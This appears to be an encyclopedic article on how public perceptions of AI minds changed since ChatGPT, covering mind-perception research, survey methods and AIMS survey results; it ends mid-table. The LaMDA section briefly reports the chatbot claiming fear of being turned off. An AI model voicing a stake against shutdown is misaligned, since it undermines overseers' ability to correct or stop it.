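# How the public's understanding of AI has changed since chatbots became widespread

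## What is a lay mental model of AI, and how is it measured?

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) means the ideas that people outside the field hold about what AI systems are, how they work, whether they can think or feel, and who should answer for what they do. Psychologists and computer scientists had studied such ideas for decades before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many people now use chatbots regularly, and researchers have surveyed large samples about AI minds, most often in the United States. Their figures often conflict, in large part because the surveys asked different questions of different groups of people.

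A mental model is a person's working idea of what a thing is, how it works and what it will do. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes mental models as internal simulations that people use to predict how a system will behave and decide how to respond. Somebody who pictures a chatbot as a search engine will expect it to look facts up, and so may trust a false answer. A mental model need not be accurate, and one person can hold several, such as a general one of "AI" and a narrower one of ChatGPT. People answer questions about the two differently. In the 2023 rounds of the AIMS survey of US adults, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), people rated AI in general at 67 out of 100 for thinking analytically, while a separate sample rated large language models,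 the text-generating systems behind chatbots, at 58.

Studies of lay mental models of AI often mix three kinds of idea. The first is beliefs about how AI works, such as that a chatbot predicts the next word or copies from a database. The second is mind perception, the judgement that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. The third is moral judgements about whether an AI can deserve praise or blame (which would make it a moral agent) and whether anyone can wrong it (which would make it a moral patient). People can easily hold one of these views without the others. A programmer can know how a language model works and still suspect that it feels something, and a person who is sure that a robot dog feels nothing may object to kicking it. In 2023, 61% of one AIMS sample agreed that torturing robots or AIs is wrong, but only 19% of another sample thought that any existing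 robot or AI was sentient. Some of the gap could be because the definition shown to respondents included machines that may exist in the future, but moral answers are still a poor measure of what people believe about AI minds.

### Agency, experience and moral judgement

Much of the research divides perceived mental capacities into agency and experience, following a 2007 study of how people compare minds. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan, control oneself and act. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, including pain, pleasure and fear. Sentience and consciousness are related terms. Sentience means the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Consciousness usually means having subjective experience of any kind, but survey definitions vary, and some surveys leave it undefined.

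Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, tie moral responsibility to perceived agency and moral rights to perceived experience. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, explain the link by arguing that people understand wrongdoing through a template of two minds, an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. Blame makes sense only if the wrongdoer had the agency to foresee the harm and hold back, and concern for a victim makes sense only if the victim can be hurt. Babies and puppies, the examples in *Robots As Intentional Agents*, an article on social robots, can feel a great deal but do very little, so people protect them and do not hold them responsible. By the same reasoning, people could blame an AI that seems to plan but not to feel, without thinking it has a right to protection.

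The pairing is only a tendency, and researchers disagree about whether there are two dimensions of mind. Anthis and colleagues list rival schemes with one, three and five.

### Attributing a mind, or only acting as if

Psychologists call the attribution of human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human anthropomorphism. People do it to pets, gods and cars, but not all people and not all the time. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tried to explain the variation in *On seeing human* (2007), with a theory that rests on three factors:

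- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know human beings better than anything else, and they fall back on that knowledge when a thing looks, sounds or acts like one.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is around them, and crediting a thing with intentions is a quick way to make sense of it.
- **Sociality motivation.** People who lack company look for it elsewhere.

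Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested effectance motivation in five studies and found, among other things, that people anthropomorphized a nonhuman agent more when it seemed unpredictable. A chatbot would encourage anthropomorphism in three ways, because it writes like a person, answers the same question differently on different days and is available to a lonely user at midnight. It is harder to tell whether a remark such as "my laptop hates me" expresses a belief or is a figure of speech. Epley, as quoted in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, leans towards belief, because the brain regions active when people considered objects were the same ones they use to infer other people's mental states.

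A rival account, known as "computers are social actors", does not rely on the belief. Its best-known statement is *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996). In the standard example, people work with a computer and then rate its performance. They give kinder ratings when they enter them on that computer than on a different one, just as they would spare the feelings of a person who asked for feedback. Reeves and Nass held that such responses are automatic and come from human evolution, since for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. Their participants did not think it reasonable to be polite to a machine and did not think that they had been.

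Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) extended this idea in *Can computers be teammates?*, in which 56 students ranked items for survival in a desert and then discussed the ranking with a computer. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer felt more like its teammates, found its information friendlier and better, and moved their rankings closer to its suggestions, even though the computer gave everyone the same information. The researchers interpreted this as students behaving "as if" computers warranted human treatment while knowing that they did not.

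Reeves and Nass disagree with Epley and his co-authors in calling anthropomorphism rare, partly because of how they define the word. Reeves and Nass use it to mean mistakenly believing that an object is human, which goes much further than crediting the object with a motive or a mood.

The politeness result also failed to replicate. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the original experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university, where the original had 10 in each condition. Participants in the original rated the computer 5.6 when it asked about itself and 4.5 when another computer asked. In the repeat, both ratings were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new, but the participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data and been polite to both. A desktop computer that prints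 canned praise is also very different from a chatbot, so the result does not settle how people treat chatbots now.

Despite the failed replication, it remains true that how people treat a chatbot does not by itself show what they believe about it. A person who thanks ChatGPT may think it appreciates thanks, or may be following a habit. Asking people is a more direct way to learn what they believe, although it misses responses they are unaware of.

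### Ways of asking

Researchers ask about people's mental models of AI in several ways. Of the items below, the first three come from Anthis and colleagues, the last comes from Pauketat and colleagues, and the metaphor item is an illustration.

| Instrument | Sample item | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | How far do current AIs experience emotions? (paraphrased) | 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") |
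| Agree–disagree statement | "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" | Six grades of agreement, or "no opinion" |
| Yes/no/not sure question | "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist … are sentient?" | One of three options |
| Open-ended metaphor | "AI is like a …" | The respondent's own words |
| Experimental vignette | A short description of an imaginary AI, in two or more versions | Ratings, compared between the groups that read each version |

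Small changes in wording can affect survey answers. In one sample, 56% of Americans agreed with the statement about respect when it referred to robots and AIs in general, while 71% of another sample agreed when it referred to *sentient* robots and AIs. A headline that omits "sentient" presents a judgement about AIs that are sentient as a view about today's chatbots.

Researchers can use open-ended questions to find out what people think a word means. Pauketat and colleagues asked 124 US adults to define sentience, and their definitions included thinking, awareness and consciousness as well as feeling. Another 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to sentience, and these included free will and human-like intelligence alongside pain and pleasure. A respondent who says that AI is sentient may therefore mean little more than that it is clever. Anthis and colleagues guard against this by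 printing their definition on every page where the word occurs, which helps respondents who read it. However, researchers have to sort open-ended answers into categories, and someone else might sort them differently.

Researchers use vignettes to find causes. Pauketat and colleagues invented an office assistant named Corion and randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of it. One experiment varied Corion's autonomy, the capacity to set one's own goals and act without direction, which some studies treat as part of agency. Corion either could or could not turn itself on and change its own goals. Another experiment varied its sentience, so that Corion either felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze or felt nothing. Describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points out of 100, and describing it as autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by about 30.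 People who hear of one capacity evidently infer the other, so agency and experience are less separate in lay thinking than in the theory. Vignettes cannot show how many people believe such things of a real system, because the experimenter presents Corion's feelings as fact.

### One respondent, two answers

Suppose that a woman called Dana takes a survey in which she uses a slider to rate how far current AIs experience emotions. She has used a chatbot that apologised and sounded cheerful. She doubts that it felt anything, but zero seems too definite, so she chooses 35. On the next page, she reads that sentience is the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering, and she answers "no" when asked whether any existing AI has it.

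Dana's two answers are consistent. The slider let her express a degree of resemblance, or just some doubt, without committing to a claim. The second question made her decide whether the evidence was good enough to make one, and she decided it was not. An analyst who counts everyone above zero as seeing some emotion in AI will classify Dana as a believer, while one who counts only "yes" answers will classify her as a sceptic.

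Averages have the same problem. A mean of 35 could come from a hundred people like Dana, none of whom would say "yes", or from 35 people at 100 and 65 at zero. So a slider average does not measure the percentage of people who believe something, although the two numbers look alike in print. In the main 2023 AIMS sample, the average for experiencing emotions was 36.8, while 18.8% of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% said that none was, and 39.0% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, as a survey without that option in effect does, raises the share who said that some AI was sentient to 31%.

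### Who answers

The AIMS survey is a repeated cross-section, in which a new sample answers the same questions each round. This design shows change in the population but not in individuals. If the share of people who hold a belief stays at 20%, nobody may have changed their mind, or a tenth of the population may have adopted the belief while another tenth dropped it.

Samples also differ in how researchers recruit people. For a probability-based panel, researchers draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there. An opt-in or convenience sample consists of volunteers, whom companies find through advertisements, reward sites and standing panels. Researchers who match volunteers to the census on age, sex, race and education often call the sample representative, but the volunteers may still differ from the population in other ways. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are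 about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online samples of US adults from 2021 with official statistics. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who say "yes" to almost anything. About 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, against 1–2% on the probability-based panels. Such responses can greatly inflate estimates of rare beliefs. If 5% of the public truly thought chatbots were conscious and 8% of a sample said "yes" regardless, the survey would report nearly 13%. The AIMS samples come from commercial panels such as Ipsos iSay and Dynata, and are matched and weighted to the census. The researchers also remove people who fail an attention check, which should catch some careless respondents but not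 all.

Most of the experiments also use volunteers, often from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the levels measured describe the volunteers, not the whole country. Fears that such volunteers now let chatbots answer for them look exaggerated so far. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users in the United States, Britain and Canada with their Prolific records and found AI help in 1% of about 713,000 submissions. Other suppliers of volunteers may be worse. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a comparison of 13 companies in which 12 had almost no suspect answers and one had about 16%.

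The margin of error describes how far a survey result may be from the true figure because researchers asked a sample instead of everybody. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the answers split evenly, the margin is 3 percentage points either way for 1,100 people and 6.9 for a subgroup of 200. Comparing two surveys combines the error of both, so a change between two surveys of 1,100 people has a margin of about 4.2 points, and a rise of 3 could be chance.

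*Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains that the margin-of-error formula strictly holds only for probability samples. Since 2015, AAPOR has let pollsters report a measure of precision for volunteer samples if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions (AAPOR 2016). The ±3 points that Anthis and colleagues give for the AIMS survey are best read as a reflection of sample size. They don't account for the habits of paid volunteers or the wording of the question.

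## What minds did people see in machines before 2022?

Before 2022, most studies of how people perceive artificial minds were about robots. The best known, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), introduced the division into agency and experience. Later researchers took their questions, and often their assumptions, from it.

### Thirteen characters, two dimensions

Gray and colleagues chose 13 characters for people to compare. Seven were living humans: a seven-week fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot head built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s. Each character had a photograph and a short description. Kismet's description, reprinted in *Supporting Online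 Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, is of a "sociable" robot that perceives people's social signals and sends back "his own signals" through gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. That wording may have encouraged people to see a mind in Kismet.

Each respondent picked one of 24 surveys. Eighteen were about a mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and six were about a personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. The respondent then compared 13 characters two at a time on that single question, rating all 78 pairs on a five-point scale from "much more" for one character, through "both equally", to "much more" for the other.

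For each capacity, the researchers averaged the ratings each character received, which gave them 18 sets of 13 scores. They then used factor analysis, which finds sets of scores that rise and fall together and summarises them with a few underlying dimensions, or factors. Two factors explained 97% of the variation. The researchers named the first experience, and eleven capacities mainly followed it: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They named the second agency, and the other seven mainly followed it: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

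Some capacities fit their factor much better than others. A loading shows how closely a capacity follows a factor, with 1 as the maximum. Hunger had a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control was almost the exact reverse. Consciousness counts as an experience item, but its loadings were 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. People thought the characters they considered more conscious were also better at planning and remembering.

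Experience and agency each account for about 48% of the variation after rotation, a standard step that spreads the variation between factors to make them easier to interpret. This figure comes from squaring and adding each factor's published loadings. The paper reports 88% for experience and only 8% for agency, which makes agency look minor, but those percentages describe the factors before rotation.

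The robot Kismet scored moderately on agency and very low on experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places it between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency, and roughly level with the dead woman on experience. Similarly, God scored high on agency and low on experience. These scores are relative, because respondents only compared one character with another. Someone could think that neither a robot nor a chimpanzee had much self-control and still rank the robot higher.

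The study also provided the first evidence linking agency to responsibility and experience to moral rights. Across the 13 characters, how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

The data came from 2,399 surveys completed by 2,040 people, or about 100 surveys for each question. The respondents were volunteers who followed links from research groups and from websites that list psychology studies. Their average age was 30, 64% were women, 78% were white and 70% were Christian, and some lived outside the United States. Republicans credited the robot with less agency than Democrats did. This is weak evidence of a political divide, because the researchers made 234 comparisons between groups of respondents. They found 23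 statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 12.

### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that the 2007 design shows how people sort beings, not how they sort mental capacities. A respondent who compares 13 characters on joy alone never has to consider whether joy goes together with pain. Weisman and colleagues instead had each person rate one character on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first two studies, 405 and 406 people rated either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what each can do. In the fourth study, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. All were US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

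In every study, the capacities fell into three groups, which Weisman and colleagues named body (bodily sensations, along with free will), heart (social emotions and moral self-control) and mind (perception, memory and the pursuit of goals). Each of the 2007 dimensions spans more than one of these groups.

| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, pain, fear | Experience | Body |
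| Pride, embarrassment | Experience | Heart |
| Telling right from wrong, self-restraint | Agency | Heart |
| Remembering, communicating, working toward a goal | Agency | Mind |
| Seeing, detecting sounds | Not asked | Mind |
| Having free will | Not asked | Body |

The number of dimensions depends largely on whether people are comparing beings or thinking through the abilities of one being, so the two results don't contradict each other. Weisman and colleagues repeated the original comparison task with 248 people and found two dimensions much like the original ones. They found two again when another 549 people did the comparison task with all 40 capacities, which shows that the longer list was not the reason for the difference.

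The choice of scheme affects what it means to say that a machine has "some agency". In the two-dimensional scheme, people see a robot as able to act to some extent but hardly able to feel. Their ratings of 40 capacities don't fit that division neatly. People readily agreed that robots can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences in the broad sense, but denied them several kinds of agency, including free will and telling right from wrong. In the three-part scheme of mind, heart and body, people gave robots part of a mind and very little heart or body. This scheme also allows for a machine that seems to have emotions but no bodily needs. A survey that averages pain and embarrassment into one experience score would miss that combination, which a talking program with no body is most likely to suggest.

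Other researchers have found different structures. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, US adults who judged the minds of infants and children separated social connection, such as love and humour, from negative feelings, such as distress and frustration. Every version of the analysis still separated bodily sensation from thinking. This distinction matters most for machines, because people attribute thinking to them rather than bodily sensation.

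### Why a feeling machine is unsettling

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) used the two dimensions to explain the "uncanny valley", the unease some people feel at robots that look almost human. They proposed that a humanlike face is disturbing because it suggests the machine can feel, which people do not expect of machines.

For their first experiment, they recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a childlike robot, filmed either from the front or from behind, where only wires and components were visible. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), people who saw the robot's face reported more unease than those who saw it from behind (1.77 against 1.32). They also credited it with more experience (1.71 against 1.30), but not more agency.

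The second experiment used written descriptions instead of a face. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer that was either simply powerful, able to plan and control itself, or able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". The computer that could feel scored 3.27 for unease, the one that could plan 1.36 and the simply powerful one 1.22. In the third experiment, with 44 participants, a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear was more unsettling (2.88) than a normal man (1.88) or a man who could not plan (1.98). Gray and Wegner concluded that people are happy for robots to do things but not to feel things, and suggested that "a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions" might be unnerving too.

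The groups in the second and third experiments had only about 15 people each, with an average age of 19. A computer that gets hungry is a much stranger idea than one that plans ahead, so some of the unease may have come from novelty. When 28 other people rated how well various terms described typical humans and computers, their ratings of the two differed about as much for agency as for experience. That fits poorly with the view that people think machines lack feeling more than they lack the ability to plan.

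Later work supports this ordering but suggests that agency can be unsettling too. In the four online experiments of *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (2020), readers found robots that could plan eerier than robots presented as mere tools, and robots that had feelings eerier still. The differences shrank when the robot was meant for nursing, where people may welcome some sensitivity.

None of this shows that people believed machines had feelings, since the researchers made up the ones that did. The supercomputer described only as powerful is better evidence of what people believed about real computers. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 1.03 for experience and 1.83 for agency. Even its agency was low on this scale, although Kismet's had looked moderate when ranked against frogs and babies.

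### Robot videos and voice assistants

By the late 2010s, researchers could ask about machines that people had seen online or had at home. In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) showed each of 160 paid volunteers from Prolific one of five videos. Two showed the dog-like Spot and two showed the humanoid Atlas, both Boston Dynamics robots. In one video of each, the robot showed off its skills, and in the other, a person hit or shoved it. The fifth video showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

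People credited Spot with more mind than the humanoid Atlas, and rated Spot as more conscious when nobody was hurting it. The researchers had expected a humanlike body and mistreatment to make people see more mind in a robot, but neither did. Still, people thought the mistreated Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than the mistreated Spot. The unharmed Spot surprised viewers by opening a door, so Küster and colleagues concluded that behaviour affects mind perception more than looks do. But the videos differed in many other ways, and Spot looks like a dog, an animal that people readily believe has feelings. Appearance did have an effect in *Robots with Display Screens*, where people saw more mind in a robot when its screen displayed a more humanlike face.

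People's reactions to a video of a robot also may not carry over to a robot in the room. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments on how the way a robot is introduced and behaves affects the mind people see in it. Both introduction and behaviour had an effect in virtual settings, but not in real-world ones. Most research before 2022 relied on photographs, clips and written descriptions, so it may exaggerate how easily a few cues can change how people see a machine.

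People saw no more mind in voice assistants than in robots. Ladak and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which people rated eight real machines, including Alexa, Siri, the Roomba, Atlas and Sophia, a robot that gives speeches. The humanoids Sophia and Atlas scored highest on both agency and experience. Respondents rated all eight machines above a human fetus but below a frog in agency, and below the fetus in experience.

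That last result seems to conflict with the 2007 study, in which Kismet ranked above a chimpanzee. People may have become less impressed by machines as they got used to them, but a simpler explanation is that the two studies used different machines, descriptions and comparison characters. Kismet's description was all about its social skills, whereas people who own a Roomba have seen it get stuck. "Moderate agency" was not a fixed amount, so later surveys could not use it to measure growth.

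### What people were picturing

When asked about "robots" or "AI", one respondent may think of a factory arm and another of an android from a film, so they are in effect answering different questions. In a thesis on attitudes towards robots, Naneva presents evidence that people picture robots in varied ways and that this may explain some of the differences in their attitudes.

Researchers also had particular machines in mind. Weisman and colleagues (2017) listed a self-driving car, a robotic caregiver and a virtual personal assistant as technologies that people needed to make sense of. The article *I, Robot* opens with Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina*, whom viewers soon come to see as a person with feelings. In *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) used an embodied example, robots, even when defining artificial intelligences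 in general.

The first AIMS survey shows how small a place chatbots had in the subject just before ChatGPT. In November and December 2021, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*) asked 1,232 US adults how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI. Five were robots, and the closest to a chatbot were "AI personal assistants" and "complex language algorithms", a phrase that probably meant little to most respondents.

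Stories may have shaped people's answers more than owning a device did. In that survey, owning a robotic or AI device did not predict people's moral consideration of AIs, but exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five of the six measures. The exposure score also counted how often people interacted with responsive machines, so it does not fully separate the effect of stories from that of everyday contact. Direct experience with advanced robots was rare. Küster's volunteers rated their familiarity with Atlas at 2.4 out of 7, and even with the Roomba at only 3.7.

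All this makes it risky to compare ratings of robots from before 2022 with later ratings of ChatGPT. Unlike Kismet and Sophia, ChatGPT writes essays and has no face. Many people who now rate ChatGPT have used it, but hardly anyone who rated Kismet had encountered it. If a respondent in 2015 pictured a film android and a respondent in 2025 pictured a text box, the second might give a lower score for emotion even if both would rate any given machine the same. The choice of machine makes a large difference even within one survey. When Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US adults about 14 AIs, average agency ratings ranged from 22 out of 100 for Jennie, a robot puppy that ranked highest for experience, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

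The scales also differ. The 2007 scores came from ranking characters against one another, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 50 on a 0–100 slider has no equivalent on the 2007 scale.

### LaMDA

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed that LaMDA, a chatbot system the company had not yet opened to the public, was sentient. Lemoine had started talking to it in 2021 to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He published an edited transcript in which LaMDA's replies included claims to be aware of its own existence and afraid of being turned off. Google said its staff had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. The company placed Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. Most AI researchers who commented publicly also rejected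 his conclusion.

The news coverage brought a mass audience to a question that mostly philosophers, psychologists and screenwriters had considered, which was whether machines can feel. It also shifted attention from a machine's appearance to the text it produced. LaMDA had no face or body to suggest feelings, and Lemoine based his case on its text. Psychologists had spent 15 years showing people pictures of robots and asking whether the robots could feel, but had seldom studied a machine that produced text claiming feelings. Lemoine also knew more about such systems than nearly all the participants in those studies, so technical knowledge evidently does not stop people from believing that a machine can feel.

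One engineer's conviction does not show what the public thought, and the AIMS survey cannot show whether the story changed people's views. The survey's first round ended in December 2021, six months before the story broke, and the next took place in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

Before ChatGPT, people in these studies credited robots and voice assistants with some agency, more than they gave a fetus but much less than they gave an adult, and with very little capacity for pain, hunger or emotion. They probably did not think this agency included free will or a sense of right and wrong. These findings come from self-selected visitors to psychology websites, paid online volunteers, and students and passers-by in one Massachusetts city. Most were American, and none of the samples was drawn at random from a national population. The 2021 AIMS sample comes closest to describing a whole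 country, the United States.

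## Has the public come to see more mind in AI since ChatGPT?

Americans rated AI as slightly more able to think and feel in 2023 than in 2021, but the increase had disappeared by the end of 2024. The share who say that some existing AI is sentient has hardly changed since before ChatGPT. Most of this evidence comes from the AIMS survey, which began a year before ChatGPT's release and has used nearly the same questions since.

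### How the AIMS survey works

The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, is an American nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of being, including any AI that can feel. It therefore has a stake in the results, but it registers its plans in advance and publishes its data and analysis code, and its latest results go against its cause. The dates and sample sizes of the five main rounds, or waves, come from the institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

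| Main wave | When | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November–December | 1,232 |
| 2023 | April–June | 1,169 |
| 2024 | November–December | 1,099 |
| 2025 | November | 1,151 |
| 2026 | November | 1,344 |

Each new sample answers the same set of 86 questions. The institute also ran one-off supplements in 2023 and 2025. The 2023 supplement is easy to confuse with the 2024 wave because both happened to have 1,099 respondents.

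On four of the questions, respondents use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how far current AIs think analytically, are rational, experience emotions and have feelings. The first two concern agency and the last two experience, and the researchers average all four into a mind perception index. The index doesn't cover other aspects of agency, such as planning and self-control, or of experience, such as pain and hunger.

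The sliders are in a part of the questionnaire about the moral standing of AIs, which also includes questions about torturing or reprogramming them, according to Pauketat and colleagues' report on the 2021 wave. Thinking about AIs as possible victims may raise people's ratings. Since the setting was the same in later waves, it should affect the level of the ratings more than the trend. The only wording change in 2023 was to the codes that people typed for "never" and "already happened" when guessing the year of a future event.

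### The rise between 2021 and 2023

All four ratings went up after ChatGPT's release, according to the averages that Anthis and colleagues published.

| Current AIs are capable of… | Dimension | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | Agency | 62.7 | 67.1 | +4.4 |
| Being rational | Agency | 51.4 | 53.8 | +2.4 |
| Experiencing emotions | Experience | 34.3 | 36.8 | +2.5 |
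| Having feelings | Experience | 33.7 | 36.5 | +2.8 |

Some of this could be chance, since different people took part each time. The standard error of a change measures how much it would typically vary from one pair of random samples to another, and for these sliders it is a little over one point. The rise in analytical thought is about 4 standard errors, while the rise in emotions is only about 2. If opinion had not changed, a difference of 4 standard errors or more would turn up in about one in 16,000 comparisons, and a difference of 2 or more in about one in 22.

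Anthis and colleagues nevertheless report p-values below 0.001 for both changes, based on a regression. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed, and a p-value below 0.001 requires a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. The change in the published averages for emotions is well below that. A regression can make an estimate more precise by adjusting for who the respondents were, but it would have to reduce the standard error by about 40% to reach that threshold, which would be unusual.

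In the institute's own report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues are more cautious. They made 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023, of which chance alone should make four or five look significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine changes remained significant after they corrected for this. They single out analytical thought as the main gain in mind perception and do not mention emotions or feelings. Under the standard version of their correction, a tenth change would have needed a p-value below about 0.005, so a change of 2 standard errors, with a p-value of nearly 0.05, would not have qualified. It is therefore fairly certain that Americans came to see AI as better at analytical thinking, but much less certain that they came to see it as more emotional.

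Even the larger change was only about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If one picked a respondent at random from each year, the one from 2023 would give the higher rating for analytical thought about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no change. This is a modest shift, given that a program able to write essays and computer code had become famous in the meantime. Americans already gave AI 62.7 out of 100 for analytical thought in 2021, which left less room for a rise than the ratings of feeling did.

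### What did not change

The AIMS survey also includes four questions about people's general tendency to anthropomorphize, and the answers stayed level between 2021 and 2023. Americans had evidently not become more inclined to see minds in things generally, so the change in the slider ratings had to do with AI in particular.

Answers to the yes/no question on sentience also hardly changed. In 2021, 18% of respondents said that some existing robot or AI was sentient, compared with 19% in 2023, 17% in 2024 and 17% in 2026. The margin of error for the change between 2021 and 2026 is about 3 percentage points either way, which rules out a large shift, such as a doubling, but not a change of a point or two. If talking to chatbots convinced millions of people that AI can feel, about as many others must have stopped believing it, because the total stayed about the same.

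In its summary of the five waves, the Sentience Institute writes that in 2023 "more people saw AI as experiencing emotions and having feelings." But the figures it had published were average ratings, not shares of people, and the share who said "yes" to sentience rose by less than a percentage point.

### After 2023

By November 2026, average ratings for emotions and feelings had fallen back to their 2021 levels, about 34 out of 100. Most or all of the fall had happened by the end of 2024, but the institute's announcement doesn't show this because it compares only 2021, 2023 and 2026. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a mind perception index of 45.6 for the 2024 wave. Averaging the four ratings in the table above gives 45.5 for 2021 and 48.6 for 2023. The 2024 figure is not weighted to match the census, but the sample closely resembled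 the population, so weighting would probably change it little.

AI systems improved enormously at reasoning between 2023 and 2026, so ratings of agency, such as analytical thought, might have kept rising while ratings of experience, such as emotion, fell back. The institute's 2026 announcement did not include analytical thought, and for 2024 it reported only the index. The index still narrows down the possibilities, because an average of 45.6 means that the four ratings added up to about 182. In 2023 the two agency ratings alone added up to 120.9. If they had stayed there, the ratings for emotions and feelings would have added up to about 61.5, an average of about 31, which is lower than in 2021. If emotions and feelings had already returned to their 2021 levels, the agency ratings must have done so too.

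The second possibility fits better with the 2026 results, in which ratings for emotions and feelings matched those of 2021 rather than falling below them. If it is right, people gave AI no more credit for thinking in late 2024 than before ChatGPT, even though the systems could do far more. People may judge a machine against what they now expect of machines, just as a calculator no longer seems clever. But this is an inference from a single average, and the agency ratings could have climbed again in 2025 or 2026.

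Many of the people giving these ratings had little experience with AI. In the 2024 wave, two years after ChatGPT's release, only 29% of respondents said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. The same question covered other experiences, such as reading a book about AI ethics, talking about AI with a friend or seeing someone abuse a robot, and 48% said they had had none of them. Some had surely talked to an AI without thinking of it that way, for example when they asked a phone for directions. Still, a large part of the public was rating AI from hearsay, so the averages reflect their ideas as much as those of regular users.

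On another item in 2026, almost 70% of respondents agreed that "most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*). Someone who privately suspects that a chatbot feels something may therefore expect friends and family to disagree.

### Lower ratings for language models

In the main waves, researchers ask about "robots/AIs", a category that includes factory arms, chess programs and chatbots. In the 2023 supplement, they asked specifically about large language models. Anthis and colleagues found that people saw less mind in these models than other respondents saw in robots and AIs in general. For analytical thought, the average rating was 58 for large language models and 67 for robots and AIs, a difference far too large to be chance.

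This is surprising, since language models had just impressed so many people. One reason could be that few people in mid-2023 knew the term "large language model", even with a definition in front of them, whereas they could take "robot/AI" to mean whatever they found most impressive, including something from a film. The surveys also differed in topic. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the supplement as mainly about risk and regulation, and the main waves as about morality. Respondents who have just considered whether AI could cause human extinction may be less inclined to call it rational. Because the topic and the name changed together, the gap cannot be attributed to either one alone.

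The supplement had a longer list of capacities. To the four usual sliders the researchers added ten more, most of which have to do with agency:

- self-awareness and situational awareness
- controlling themselves
- seeking power
- having their own motivations and deciding their own goals
- understanding human values and upholding them
- maintaining goals that are safe for humans
- being friendly with humans

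They then ran a factor analysis on the ratings, as in the 2007 study of 13 characters. Three factors fitted the ratings well, while one fitted badly and two somewhat better.

| Group | Capacities that mainly followed it (loadings) |
|---|---|
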